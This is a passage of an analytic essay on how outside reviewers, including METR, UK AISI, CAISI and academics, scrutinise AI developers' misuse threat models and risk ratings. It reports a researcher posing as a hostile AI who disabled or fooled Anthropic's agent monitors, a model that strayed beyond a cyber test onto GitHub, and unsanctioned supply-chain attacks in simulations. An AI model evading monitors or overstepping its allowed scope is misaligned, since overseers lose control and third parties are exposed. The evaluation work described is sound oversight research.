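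The review also reports that Anthropic's decision to raise its rating of misalignment risk "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. A reader of the rest of the report would have learned only that Anthropic thought its own arguments probably still supported the lower rating.

Only some of this needed inside access. Nobody outside could have known about the internal dispute or judged how much the blacked-out incident mattered. But outsiders could raise the worry that Anthropic's tests have become less informative because its models have in some way trained on them. thezvi raises a version of this worry using only the public text, although the blogger had also read Claude's review.

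It is hard to say how far to trust this Claude model's review. The model has no salary to protect, but Anthropic trained it, chose its question and decided what it could read, and it was assessing the reliability of models much like itself. If Claude models share a blind spot about their own behaviour, a review by one of them is especially unlikely to reveal it. The specific criticisms deserve more weight than the general praise because Anthropic's staff could check them against the records.

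The question Anthropic asked also limits what such a review can find. Comparing a draft with what the company knows will catch spin and convenient omissions, but not something the company has failed to notice. In February, a model with the same instructions would have found that the report faithfully reflected what its writers believed, but they didn't know that the filters were off. Because it had the code, the model might have found the flag, but only by going beyond what Anthropic had asked.

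Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said the reassuring passage and the training-data failures would have been worth addressing more fully with more time. It published the report without addressing them further, and with the account of the incident still blacked out.

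## Contracted evaluators

Claude's criticisms became public only because Anthropic published them. An outside organisation can write its own account of a risk assessment's flaws, and its staff don't depend on the developer for promotion. But a contracted evaluator sees private material only if the developer agrees to share it, and that agreement often also settles which questions the evaluator may ask and who approves the text. These terms, fixed before the work starts, heavily influence what the evaluator finds and what the public hears about it.

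### What developers want from outside assessors

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which draws on member companies' practices, gives confirmation, robustness and supplementation as the three purposes of outside assessment.

Confirmation means checking work the developer has already done. Assessors may rerun the developer's tests, usually only those with surprising results or scores close to a threshold. Or they may do a methodology review, examining how the developer designed and scored its tests without rerunning them. For example, a reviewer might notice that a test of pathogen knowledge measures general microbiology more than the ability to make a weapon. Holistic review is also a form of confirmation.

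Robustness means testing the developer's conclusion with methods the assessor chooses. The assessor may measure dangerous abilities with its own tasks or attack the safeguards the way a malicious user would.

Supplementation means helping the developer with its own assessment, typically because the company lacks a specialist. The Frontier Model Forum thinks outside experts are particularly important for designing threat models. But an expert who helps design a threat model and later reviews it is partly reviewing their own work.

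These purposes affect which flaws an assessor is likely to find. Methodology reviewers work within the developer's framework, and the Frontier Model Forum admits that they can't catch errors that only appear when someone runs the tests. Holistic reviewers can question the framework, but they work from documents that describe how the developer meant its safeguards to operate. Actual practice can be very different, as it was with Anthropic's unfiltered contractor platforms.

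OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a similar division. Some outside laboratories run open-ended tests on unreleased models, and others review OpenAI's methods. OpenAI also asks subject experts to try its models on realistic tasks. Before it released ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, a panel of experts used a version without refusals to work through biological scenarios they had devised. They scored how much the model would help someone like themselves compared with a novice. These scores are directly relevant to the premise that AI can raise novices towards expert level, although they are experts' judgements and not results from tests of novices.

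### How an engagement runs

An engagement starts with its scope, which is the question the evaluator will answer and the time available. OpenAI leaves some scopes open so that outside teams can bring their own methods, and makes others very narrow.

The evaluator then signs a nondisclosure agreement. Illustrative passages that OpenAI has published from its agreements treat both the evaluator's own work product and the terms of the agreement as confidential. Evaluators may use their work in noncommercial research publications, but only if the publications reveal nothing confidential and OpenAI approves the text in writing first. OpenAI says it checks these texts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the published clause doesn't limit its review to those grounds.

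Under another of the published passages, what an evaluator can publish depends on how they learned it. Researchers may include in noncommercial publications what they learned from a version of the technology that OpenAI has released to the public. Restrictions on other information lapse after two years, unless it is a trade secret. So an evaluator who finds a flaw by using the public product can describe it immediately, while one who finds the same flaw in an internal document may have to get permission or wait. The company will probably have replaced the model several times within those two years.

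Once the agreement is in place, the developer shares its material. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave outside testers early versions of the model and selected results. When the work required it, OpenAI also gave them versions with fewer safeguards or let them read the model's written reasoning. Methodology reviewers mostly receive documents and transcripts, then question the people who ran the tests. The answers can change the reviewers' views, as they did when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6.

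The evaluator usually gives its findings to the developer first, often as a list of recommendations, and the developer decides which ones to follow. If the evaluator wants to publish, it sends the developer a draft for review, and the developer may ask for cuts or, under some agreements, refuse permission. The developer often publishes its own summary of the findings, as OpenAI does in its system cards, the documents it releases alongside its models.

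OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, as direct payment, subsidised use of its models, or both. It says no payment depends on the result and that some assessors decline on principle. It doesn't name those that decline, so readers have to check an evaluator's own statements to find out whether it accepted.

### METR's review of gpt-oss

In October 2025, METR published a review of OpenAI's safety testing for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that anyone can download. OpenAI can't filter what people ask a downloaded copy, see what they do with it, or take it back. Most of the safeguards in Anthropic's weapons threat model would therefore be useless here, and the main question is how dangerous someone could make the model by training it further.

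OpenAI tried to answer this by doing the harmful training itself, which it calls malicious fine-tuning. Its researchers trained the model to stop refusing and to get better at dangerous tasks, then tested whether it reached the "High" capability threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework for biological and chemical weapons or for cyberattacks. OpenAI argues that few groups outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure and skill for experiments on this scale, so it asked outside assessors to review its methods and results. This is a sensible reason for choosing a methodology review, but it means the reviewers didn't run the experiments on which the decision depended.

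METR could recommend only better elicitation (efforts during testing to bring out a model's full ability) or additional tests. Each recommendation had to be relevant to catastrophic risk and feasible within 14 business days, using data OpenAI could obtain.

OpenAI shared an early draft of its paper on the method, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of tests. The early results and the transcripts came from a different model, o4-mini, which had received the same kind of training. METR and the other reviewers then met with OpenAI's researchers to ask for clarification.

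METR sent 17 recommendations to those researchers and to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, and marked six of them as urgent. OpenAI ran its experiments on gpt-oss-120b with the reviewers' advice in hand. It told METR which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. METR then made its own count:

| Type of recommendation | Made | Adopted | Urgent | Urgent and adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
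| Better elicitation | 7 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 8 | 6 | 5 |

According to OpenAI's system card for the model, the company adopted nine recommendations. The difference may be that OpenAI counted the sixth urgent recommendation as done, while METR classed it as only partially addressed. By METR's figures, OpenAI adopted only three of the 11 non-urgent recommendations.

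Several of the recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can spot errors in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, falling short only on ProtocolQA. This one test could therefore have determined whether OpenAI classified a model as High.

METR asked for more checks on ProtocolQA. An earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, and OpenAI corrected it and reran all the models. METR also asked OpenAI to train the model on material more like the test, and OpenAI added a set of biology protocols into which o3 had deliberately introduced errors. The correction would have lowered the scores, while the extra training was meant to raise them. One would hope for changes in both directions from a reviewer seeking an accurate measurement, since a reviewer who wanted a particular answer would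 have pushed in only one.

OpenAI also published results for a version of the model that it had trained only to stop refusing, which helps to distinguish refusals from inability. In another urgent recommendation, METR had asked for plots showing how biology and cyber test scores change when the model gets more computing time to answer. OpenAI provided this for one test, but METR counted the recommendation as implemented, which seems a bit generous.

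OpenAI only partly met one urgent recommendation, which was to state clearly what makes a model High, and why. It first answered that it decides through "a holistic process that includes eval results, threat models, available safeguards, and more". When METR raised the matter again after seeing the published paper, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical weapons, but it didn't share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or the procedure for registering them.

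Pre-registration means fixing the threshold before seeing the results, so that nobody can move it afterwards to get a convenient answer. It reassures outsiders only if someone outside the company can confirm when the threshold was set. METR would ideally like OpenAI to publish its thresholds and keep them the same across models. As a compromise, it suggests that OpenAI could update them regularly but share them with the public or outside reviewers before running the tests. Anthropic's figure of 2.8 is open to many objections, but people outside the company can at least raise them.

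### What the scope excluded

METR was able to examine whether OpenAI's experiments would show how capable a maliciously trained gpt-oss could become, which was one part of OpenAI's argument. It had enough access to give specific advice on this, and OpenAI followed most of the urgent advice. METR didn't assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights.

METR also couldn't use its recommendations to challenge OpenAI's assumption that attackers would have limited resources. METR asked OpenAI to clarify how much computing power, machine-learning expertise and data attackers would have, and OpenAI set this out in its paper. But OpenAI didn't ask METR whether the AI model would be dangerous if someone with more resources got hold of it. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that does major retraining and then releases the new weights for others to use, which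 would have fallen outside the threat model.

That exclusion matters more for an open-weight model than for one behind filters. Attackers using a filtered service have to get past the safeguards themselves, so it's reasonable to ask what a person of modest means could manage. With downloadable weights, one well-funded group can do the expensive training once and publish the result, perhaps with good intentions, and a person of modest means then only has to download it. OpenAI could be right that its assumed attackers couldn't do the training themselves and still underestimate what they would eventually have.

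METR saw this problem and mentioned it in a footnote, so more access wouldn't have helped. It lacked the freedom to choose the question. The same limit applied to the threshold for High. OpenAI asked METR to consider whether OpenAI's reasons for its thresholds were clear and whether OpenAI had elicited the evidence properly, but not whether the reasons were valid.

The 14-day limit also ruled out slower kinds of evidence. A study in which novices attempt laboratory work with the model's help would test the premise about tacit knowledge, but nobody could recruit, supervise and grade the participants in that time. OpenAI's later guidelines for reviewers left out safeguards, which an earlier version had included. METR suggested a safeguard anyway, as a low priority, but OpenAI didn't adopt it. The weeks before release were the time to discuss safeguards, because nobody can add them to copies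 that people have already downloaded.

During publication review, METR removed a passage from its draft at OpenAI's request. The passage mentioned differences between OpenAI's published paper and the earlier version METR had seen, in the part about the criteria for High. OpenAI asked for the cut because it considers the content of pre-release drafts confidential. Readers know about the cut only because METR disclosed it in a footnote. METR writes that its conclusions didn't change. The differences may be trivial, but readers can't judge them, and they concern the same issue as METR's main remaining worry.

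METR's opening note on independence covers the nondisclosure agreement and OpenAI's right of approval but doesn't mention money, so it is unclear from the review whether METR took the payment that OpenAI offers its assessors.

### SecureBio and biological threat models

METR specialises mainly in what AI agents can do by themselves. Assessing the premises about novices and weapons takes biologists, and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio has many. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) reports that SecureBio's AI team tripled its headcount during 2025. Much of the team's work that year went into building tests of whether a model expands harmful biological abilities, which is harder to measure than whether it knows biology. OpenAI included SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test in the outside work on GPT-5, and Anthropic uses the same test.

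SecureBio has also reviewed a recent Anthropic risk report. Its review describes an arrangement in which an outside assessor gets all the non-public data behind a company's risk rating and answers to follow-up questions, and can then publish conclusions about the risk. This goes further than the gpt-oss review, where METR advised on the tests and left the conclusion to OpenAI. It also costs much less than running new experiments, and the assessor doesn't need a dangerous version of the model.

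Anthropic doesn't arrange this for every release. It gave outside parties a nearly final version of Mythos 5.1 to examine for some other risks, including autonomy, but disclosed no outside assessment for chemical and biological weapons. Reviewers who worked from the public evidence agreed with Anthropic's rating but found the omission highly concerning and asked for at least the kind of review SecureBio describes. Only three experts had given feedback on how much the model would help with chemical weapons, so a few more informed opinions could have made a real difference.

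OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, which would have included SecureBio for its work on GPT-5. A fee for running a test is less of a worry than a fee for reviewing a company's conclusions, because others can rerun the test. A reviewer's judgement on private data is much harder for others to check, so it would be useful for reviewers to state who paid for each such review.

### A reviewer that disagreed

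An evaluator working under an agreement can still say publicly that the developer's argument is inadequate. In May 2026, METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report about AI that automates research. Anthropic had argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. METR, which also drew on private information from its earlier review, concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim.

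Anthropic had relied on a survey of its own staff about how they used the model. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. In addition, Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one, which made the survey look slightly more reassuring than it was.

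METR still accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low, though it writes that it would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's report. More evidence had appeared since the release of Opus 4.6, including METR's own evaluations of the model and the lack of any public report that the model had automated research in a key field. The lack of reports is fairly weak evidence, since a company that had managed this might keep quiet. METR's own tests are stronger evidence, and with them it could accept the conclusion while rejecting Anthropic's argument. In the gpt-oss review, METR had no similar experiments of its own to compare with OpenAI's.

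In the version of the review that allowed for Anthropic's expected corrections, METR no longer objected to how Anthropic presented the evidence, but it still objected about AI speeding up research before fully automating it. Anthropic could easily correct a miscounted answer, but resolving the remaining objection would mean changing the argument.

It is hard to tell how common such dissent is. The public sees the reviews that evaluators completed and published, but a review that a company vetoed or an evaluator abandoned might leave no trace. In its published summary, METR describes the material Anthropic gave it but doesn't mention a fee.

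### Publishing without the companies' approval

METR got better terms for a larger project, its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. They also shared non-public information about what the models could do and how staff used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies approved which of their non-public facts METR could disclose, but they had no right to approve the public report itself. METR sent them a draft one week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments.

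The OpenAI agreement let the company withhold approval from the whole gpt-oss review, while the 2026 terms let a company hold back a detail but not stop METR from publishing its opinion. Hypothetically, METR could have written that a company's monitoring was weak but been required to leave out the incident that proved it. Readers would then get a frank judgement with less evidence to support it.

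Any company could also leave the project without public notice until it approved the use of its private information. METR named four participants, but outsiders can't tell whether any others withdrew. A company with something embarrassing to hide would have had the most reason to leave, so those that stayed may look better than the industry as a whole.

Participants could also redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR flagged a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admits was a subjective judgment. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were redacted without a note. METR says no other redacted material was important to its conclusions, and readers have to take its word for this.

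METR is unusually open about how its need for good relations with the companies affected the work. That need influenced the design, including the option to leave silently, and led METR to set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. In some cases METR left out unflattering claims because they were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment, and it avoided inviting obvious comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but says the project wasn't designed to provide robust accountability and wants clearer rules next time about what companies must disclose. The pressure it describes comes from needing to be invited back, and would exist even if no company paid it.

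According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), one of its researchers got even closer to a developer's systems, spending weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents for severe misbehaviour. Acting as a hostile AI model, the researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, so METR thinks current models would find such an attack very hard to carry out.

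The exercise dealt with misbehaving AI rather than human misuse, but someone with that kind of access could also check which products run without filters. An Anthropic employee started the collaboration, separately from the Frontier Risk Report. METR says it would like to do similar work with other companies.

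## Government testing institutes

Government institutes also depend on developers to invite them to test models. In late 2026, neither UK AISI nor the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could force a company to hand over a model for testing. But they don't rely on developers' fees, and they can use resources no contractor has, such as intelligence about real attackers.

### Access by agreement

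UK AISI has no legal power to make companies share models and relies on their goodwill, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). Writing in mid-November, they described this arrangement as under threat.

In 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, promised a bill that would make the voluntary testing agreements binding and turn UK AISI into an arm's-length body, Tech Monitor reported. Two years later, the institute still had no binding testing powers and still belonged to a government department. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether it would get binding regulatory functions. The minister, Lloyd (2025), answered in *AI Security Institute* that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use.

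The government's position shifted in October 2026, when it announced a set of security measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that the measures included changes to legislation. Soon afterwards the government tabled a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms, according to Smith's comment piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026).

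The power to inspect companies could matter more than the power to test models. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, lists the access the institute needs: a version of the model without refusals, the ability to switch safeguards off and to fine-tune, the developer's internal test results, and regular discussions with technical staff. That access wouldn't necessarily reveal something like Anthropic's contractor platforms, but inspectors who could ask for a list of every internal tool that connects to the model might find it.

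The Tony Blair Institute has argued against making UK AISI a regulator because that would threaten its standing as a trusted, independent technical body. The objection is fair if the people who test a model also decide penalties, but weaker against a law under which another authority requires the access and UK AISI runs the tests.

CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the US Commerce Department, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Under a June executive order, the administration asks companies to share previews of powerful models with the government before release, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The arrangement is voluntary,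 and the order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing before release, according to Mills's *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (2026).

Officials finalised the framework for this testing in August. The White House still hadn't released it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders couldn't check its terms. A bill introduced that month, the American AI Security Act, would make some requirements mandatory. California, New York and Illinois already have laws on the most powerful models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which are different from official testing.

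The word "voluntary" may understate CAISI's leverage, though. Mills reports that in June the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found that users could bypass the models' safeguards. A company that may need a Commerce licence has a reason to stay on good terms with the department's testers.

### When they test and what they publish

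Both institutes test models before and after release. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. NIST says developers frequently supply versions with reduced or no safeguards.

UK AISI sorts its tests into three tiers. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. If the results are worrying, staff spend one to two weeks on tests that need manual work, such as finding better ways to bring out the model's abilities. The deepest tier takes several weeks and can include studies of how much AI helps people with a harmful task.

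Companies don't always allow that long. UK AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, about a week before launch, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Four days is enough for a cyber test built in advance, but not for the slower studies with novices needed for a biological threat model.

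To save time, UK AISI designs its experiments and drafts its reports, including the kinds of headline statements it expects to make, before it receives a model. It calls this preregistration. The institute has also considered doing most of its testing on an earlier "proxy" model that resembles the one the company will release. It acknowledges that how similar the two must be is an open question.

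Neither UK AISI, in its lessons, nor NIST, in its announcement, says whether a developer may edit or block a report. UK AISI has published detailed results for named models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but NIST's announcement doesn't name any of the models in CAISI's 40-odd evaluations.

Some secrecy is reasonable. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that Canada's institute favours maximum transparency but would withhold details like biological and cyber datasets and jailbreaking methods. However, a reader usually can't tell whether an omission protects the public or a company. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objects to accepting claims about AI on faith in institutions, without verifiable evidence, and that objection applies to a government's claims as well as a company's.

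### What governments can add

Classified knowledge is most relevant to the assumption about who the attackers are, which Anthropic itself is unsure about. UK AISI writes that detailed risk modelling often needs highly sensitive information about threat actors and specific paths to harm. It works with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, the National Cyber Security Centre and the wider national security community, according to a government statement published by UK Parliament. CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified environments, and officials from across the US government give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce.

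If intelligence officers knew of a group that had already recruited a trained microbiologist, an institute could design its tests around such a person, who would need much less help than a novice. UK AISI says it tries to match its prompts to the experience of the attacker it has in mind, and suggests taking prompts from recorded interactions with AI.

But an institute may be unable to tell the developer why a premise is wrong. UK AISI wrote that it was still working out how to disclose findings that might relate to national security. In the worked example, the flaw would then have a high chance of being seen but a low chance of being reported. There is also no public evidence yet that classified information has corrected a developer's threat model, although such a correction would probably be secret too.

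To test how much a model contributes to misuse, UK AISI compares people using AI with people using existing tools like internet search, and its chemical, biological and cyber specialists attack models directly. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say it has recruited top technical people despite paying less than the private sector. The institute said it had a long way to go before it could claim to draw out everything a well-motivated attacker might get from a model, so a low score from UK AISI isn't strong evidence that a model is safe.

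Not being paid by developers matters most when an institute assesses the threshold, where the developer's judgement plays the largest part. A state institute doesn't need a client's permission to ask whether the reasons for a threshold are valid, a question that was outside METR's scope for gpt-oss. UK AISI lists the freedom to choose which risks to examine as a benefit of independence, and it has begun to identify its own capability thresholds. But it also calls itself a "constructive partner" to developers and needs continued access to their models, so working without fees doesn't remove the pressure that METR described.

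Institutes can also run the same test on rival companies' models. In April, UK AISI reported results on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second to finish. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute thinks such abilities increasingly emerge as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy.

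That comparison affects the premise about routes, because Anthropic's filters can block a route through Claude but can't stop someone from getting similar help from another company's model or from one that anyone can download. In July UK AISI reported that open-weight models trailed the leaders in its cyber tests by less than the six to ten months it had measured in 2025, but cautioned that this didn't predict whether open-weight models would match the latest jumps. A developer can look up its competitors' published scores, but it usually can't get their unreleased models with the safeguards off.

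### The hardest simulated network

On 1 December 2026, UK AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range, in every run they completed. The range simulates a company network.

Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak path planted for the models to find, and it followed many of the practices that security experts recommend. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the technical report by the institute's cyber team, describes the aim as testing whether models can find and exploit an attack path by themselves.

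| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to The Next Web. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute hadn't seen in its ranges before. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said his team had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". Twelve successes in twelve runs could reflect a true success rate of about 78%, but even that would be alarming at $168 an attempt.

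These runs test a cyber threat model's premise that breaking into a well-secured network takes an expert. No human helped, so whoever started a run would have needed a goal, a few hundred dollars and access to the model, but no hacking skill.

UK AISI's test conditions made the task easier. The network had no active defenders, and a real security team might have noticed an intruder during those 15 hours. A setup error also gave the models more starting access than the designers had intended. The range was still difficult enough that the older model failed, but these runs don't show how often the newer models would have succeeded without the error.

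The institute also tested the models with their cyber safeguards turned off, and stresses that the results don't reflect public use. The test therefore measured the models' ability but did not test the premise about routes.

OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can find and build working exploits for previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out new end-to-end attacks on hardened targets from only a high-level goal. In August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that level for Astra, which it hadn't yet released. It gave GPT-6.2 Astra the rating at launch, about two weeks before UK AISI published. The institute said its results supported the rating for both models. The results fit the second criterion better than the first, although the missing defenders and the extra access make the fit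 imperfect.

The agreement is useful because a company might exaggerate its model's power to impress customers or investors. But the developer had given its model the highest rating, so this test couldn't have revealed an underrating, which is the mistake a red cell most needs to catch.

### Has a finding changed a developer's assessment?

There appears to be no published case in which an institute's finding led a developer to change a misuse threat model or a capability rating.

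The nearest thing to a contradiction concerns how a model behaves rather than who might misuse it. Gooding notes in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as excelling at respecting task boundaries. In September, UK AISI found that the model carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Both can be true, since a model may respect boundaries in general and still overstep them more often in one kind of test.

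Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit UK AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. Developers may well have fixed many of them. Fixing a weak filter is an improvement, but it needn't change anyone's view of the attackers, the help they need or the threshold.

The lack of published cases is only weak evidence that the institutes have no influence. UK AISI aims to report to developers before release, so a company that accepted a criticism would publish only the improved assessment. METR made such changes visible by publishing how Anthropic's text changed between drafts. An institute could do the same by stating what rating the developer proposed before the tests.

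### Changing remits and security problems

Although a developer can't reassign an institute's staff, a minister can change their priorities. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and gave it closer ties to defence and a new team working with the Home Office on criminal misuse. The research group AI Now saw the change as a turn towards the use of AI in defence and national security, just as companies were bringing their models into that work. The new emphasis probably helps with threat models about weapons and hacking, but it could create a conflict of interest if the state becomes an important customer of the companies it tests.

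CAISI renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported. NIST now describes CAISI as industry's primary point of contact for testing in the US government, and says the agreements also help officials understand international competition in AI. Officials who want American companies to win have a reason to be lenient with them. The public sees so little of the CAISI testers' work that it is hard to check whether they have been lenient.

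The gap in pay creates a less visible tie, because a tester may hope to work for one of the companies later.

Institutes can also give developers good reasons for caution. In August, UK AISI disclosed that a model had gone beyond the intended scope of a cyber test and reached the software platform GitHub. Staff had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the provider's cyber filters, as was common practice. The institute said it had never seen risks around autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. It notified GitHub, and in October it described changes to its testing security. A developer could reasonably ask for such changes before sharing its next model, but one that wanted to avoid scrutiny could use the incident as an excuse.

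### The network's guidance

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, to which both institutes belong, published its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It is for outside evaluators who use existing tests that software can grade.

The network advises evaluators to score every model's answers in the same way, though they may need different prompts to bring out what each model can do. It also advises them to check automatic grading against human judgement on a sample, record each change they make to a test, and watch for models that were trained on the questions. It warns that automation can lead evaluators to favour whatever is easy for a machine to score. A reviewer could use this advice to look for errors in a developer's published benchmark results.

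The document leaves out most of what a red cell would need for a weapons threat model, including tests of safeguards, studies of how much AI helps people, expert assessment of specialised abilities, and how to interpret results. It treats threat models as a source that evaluators can use to decide whether a test is relevant. If the threat model wrongly assumes that attackers are novices, an evaluator who follows this advice may choose a test for novices and never discover the mistake.

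A companion piece by France's institute on evaluating with limited time and access, which UK AISI summarises, comes closer to addressing this problem. It recommends that evaluators first establish what decision their work will inform and which results would change that decision, then start with light tests and state the limitations in their reports. The network plans further guidance, particularly on AI agents.

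## Academic and other unaffiliated reviewers

Academics, think-tank researchers and bloggers can criticise a threat model without an invitation, and they draw on knowledge of laboratories, terrorism and past weapons programmes. No developer chooses their questions or approves their text, so they can say that a whole line of reasoning starts from a wrong assumption. But they often have to guess how the developer ran its tests.

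Academic and other unaffiliated reviewers have mostly studied misuse involving biological weapons. They have disputed the premises about attackers' skill, how much AI helps, and the threshold. They have written less about ways around the safeguards.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, think developers are too reassured by the belief that novices lack tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that is hard to put into words. They argue that when a safety assessment leans on this belief and on poor benchmarks, its writers may wrongly conclude that a model is safe. RAND, an American research institute, published the paper in December 2025. A June preprint with the same title said that assessments "mistakenly assume" that biological weapons require tacit knowledge at all.

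Brent and McKelvey's main example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian ultranationalist who built a bomb in 2011. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a University of Virginia researcher's account of their paper, explains that Breivik had no real scientific training but learned difficult chemical syntheses from the internet and solved problems as they came up. Brent and McKelvey claim that this work was more complex than handling animal viruses in a laboratory. They think tacit knowledge consists of separate abilities that can each be explained in words, and that an AI model could therefore explain them too. They questioned three models from 2024 and judged that all three gave accurate guidance on producing live poliovirus from synthetic DNA.

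The dialogues are decent evidence of what the models can put into words, but much weaker evidence that a novice could act on it. Breivik is also a single success, and people who tried something similar and gave up are much harder to find.

In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, criticizes the same assessments from the opposite side, arguing that they underrate tacit knowledge. A Soviet plant at Stepnogorsk had detailed protocols and samples for an anthrax weapon and still needed five years to produce it. The staff filled the gaps in the protocols only when scientists from the institute that had designed the weapon came to work beside them, and adapting the process to the site took three more years. On this view, AI instructions have the same limits as those protocols, and a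 novice can't tell which instructions are wrong.

Anthropic's own tests give this some support. Its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, including quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more, while others carried them forward. But the Soviet case is an imperfect guide to Anthropic's threat model, which gives priority to pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Those spread by themselves, so an attacker might need far less production and dispersal than a state anthrax programme did.

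The main question is whether a motivated person can learn the missing skill by trial and error with a patient adviser, and only laboratory trials with novices could answer it.

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed the studies then available in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* and found the evidence thin. RAND had compared 45 people planning an attack with and without a language model, and OpenAI had run a similar study with 100. Neither found a statistically significant gain. Anthropic had reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but had not given enough detail for anyone to check it. Peppin and colleagues concluded that the models available then posed no immediate risk and that researchers should study every step from the idea for an attack to the release of a pathogen.

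Peppin and colleagues' conclusion about the models was soon out of date. Within months, Anthropic reported a trial in which Opus 4 helped considerably. The reviewers' criticism of the method has held up better, since that trial also stopped at a written plan. They also noted that one contractor, Gryphon Scientific, had worked on most of the studies. Deloitte bought Gryphon in April 2024 and later graded the Opus 4 trial, so one group's idea of a good attack plan may have shaped much of the evidence. Some of Peppin's team themselves worked for Cohere and Mistral, AI developers with an interest in lighter rules.

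Anthropic can't satisfy both camps, but the dispute matters less for known weapons because Anthropic treats its strongest models as able to help people with basic technical training, and relies on filters rather than attackers' lack of skill to prevent misuse. The dispute matters more for novel weapons, where Anthropic's conclusion depends on the claim that its models can't replace scarce experts.

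### What a high score means

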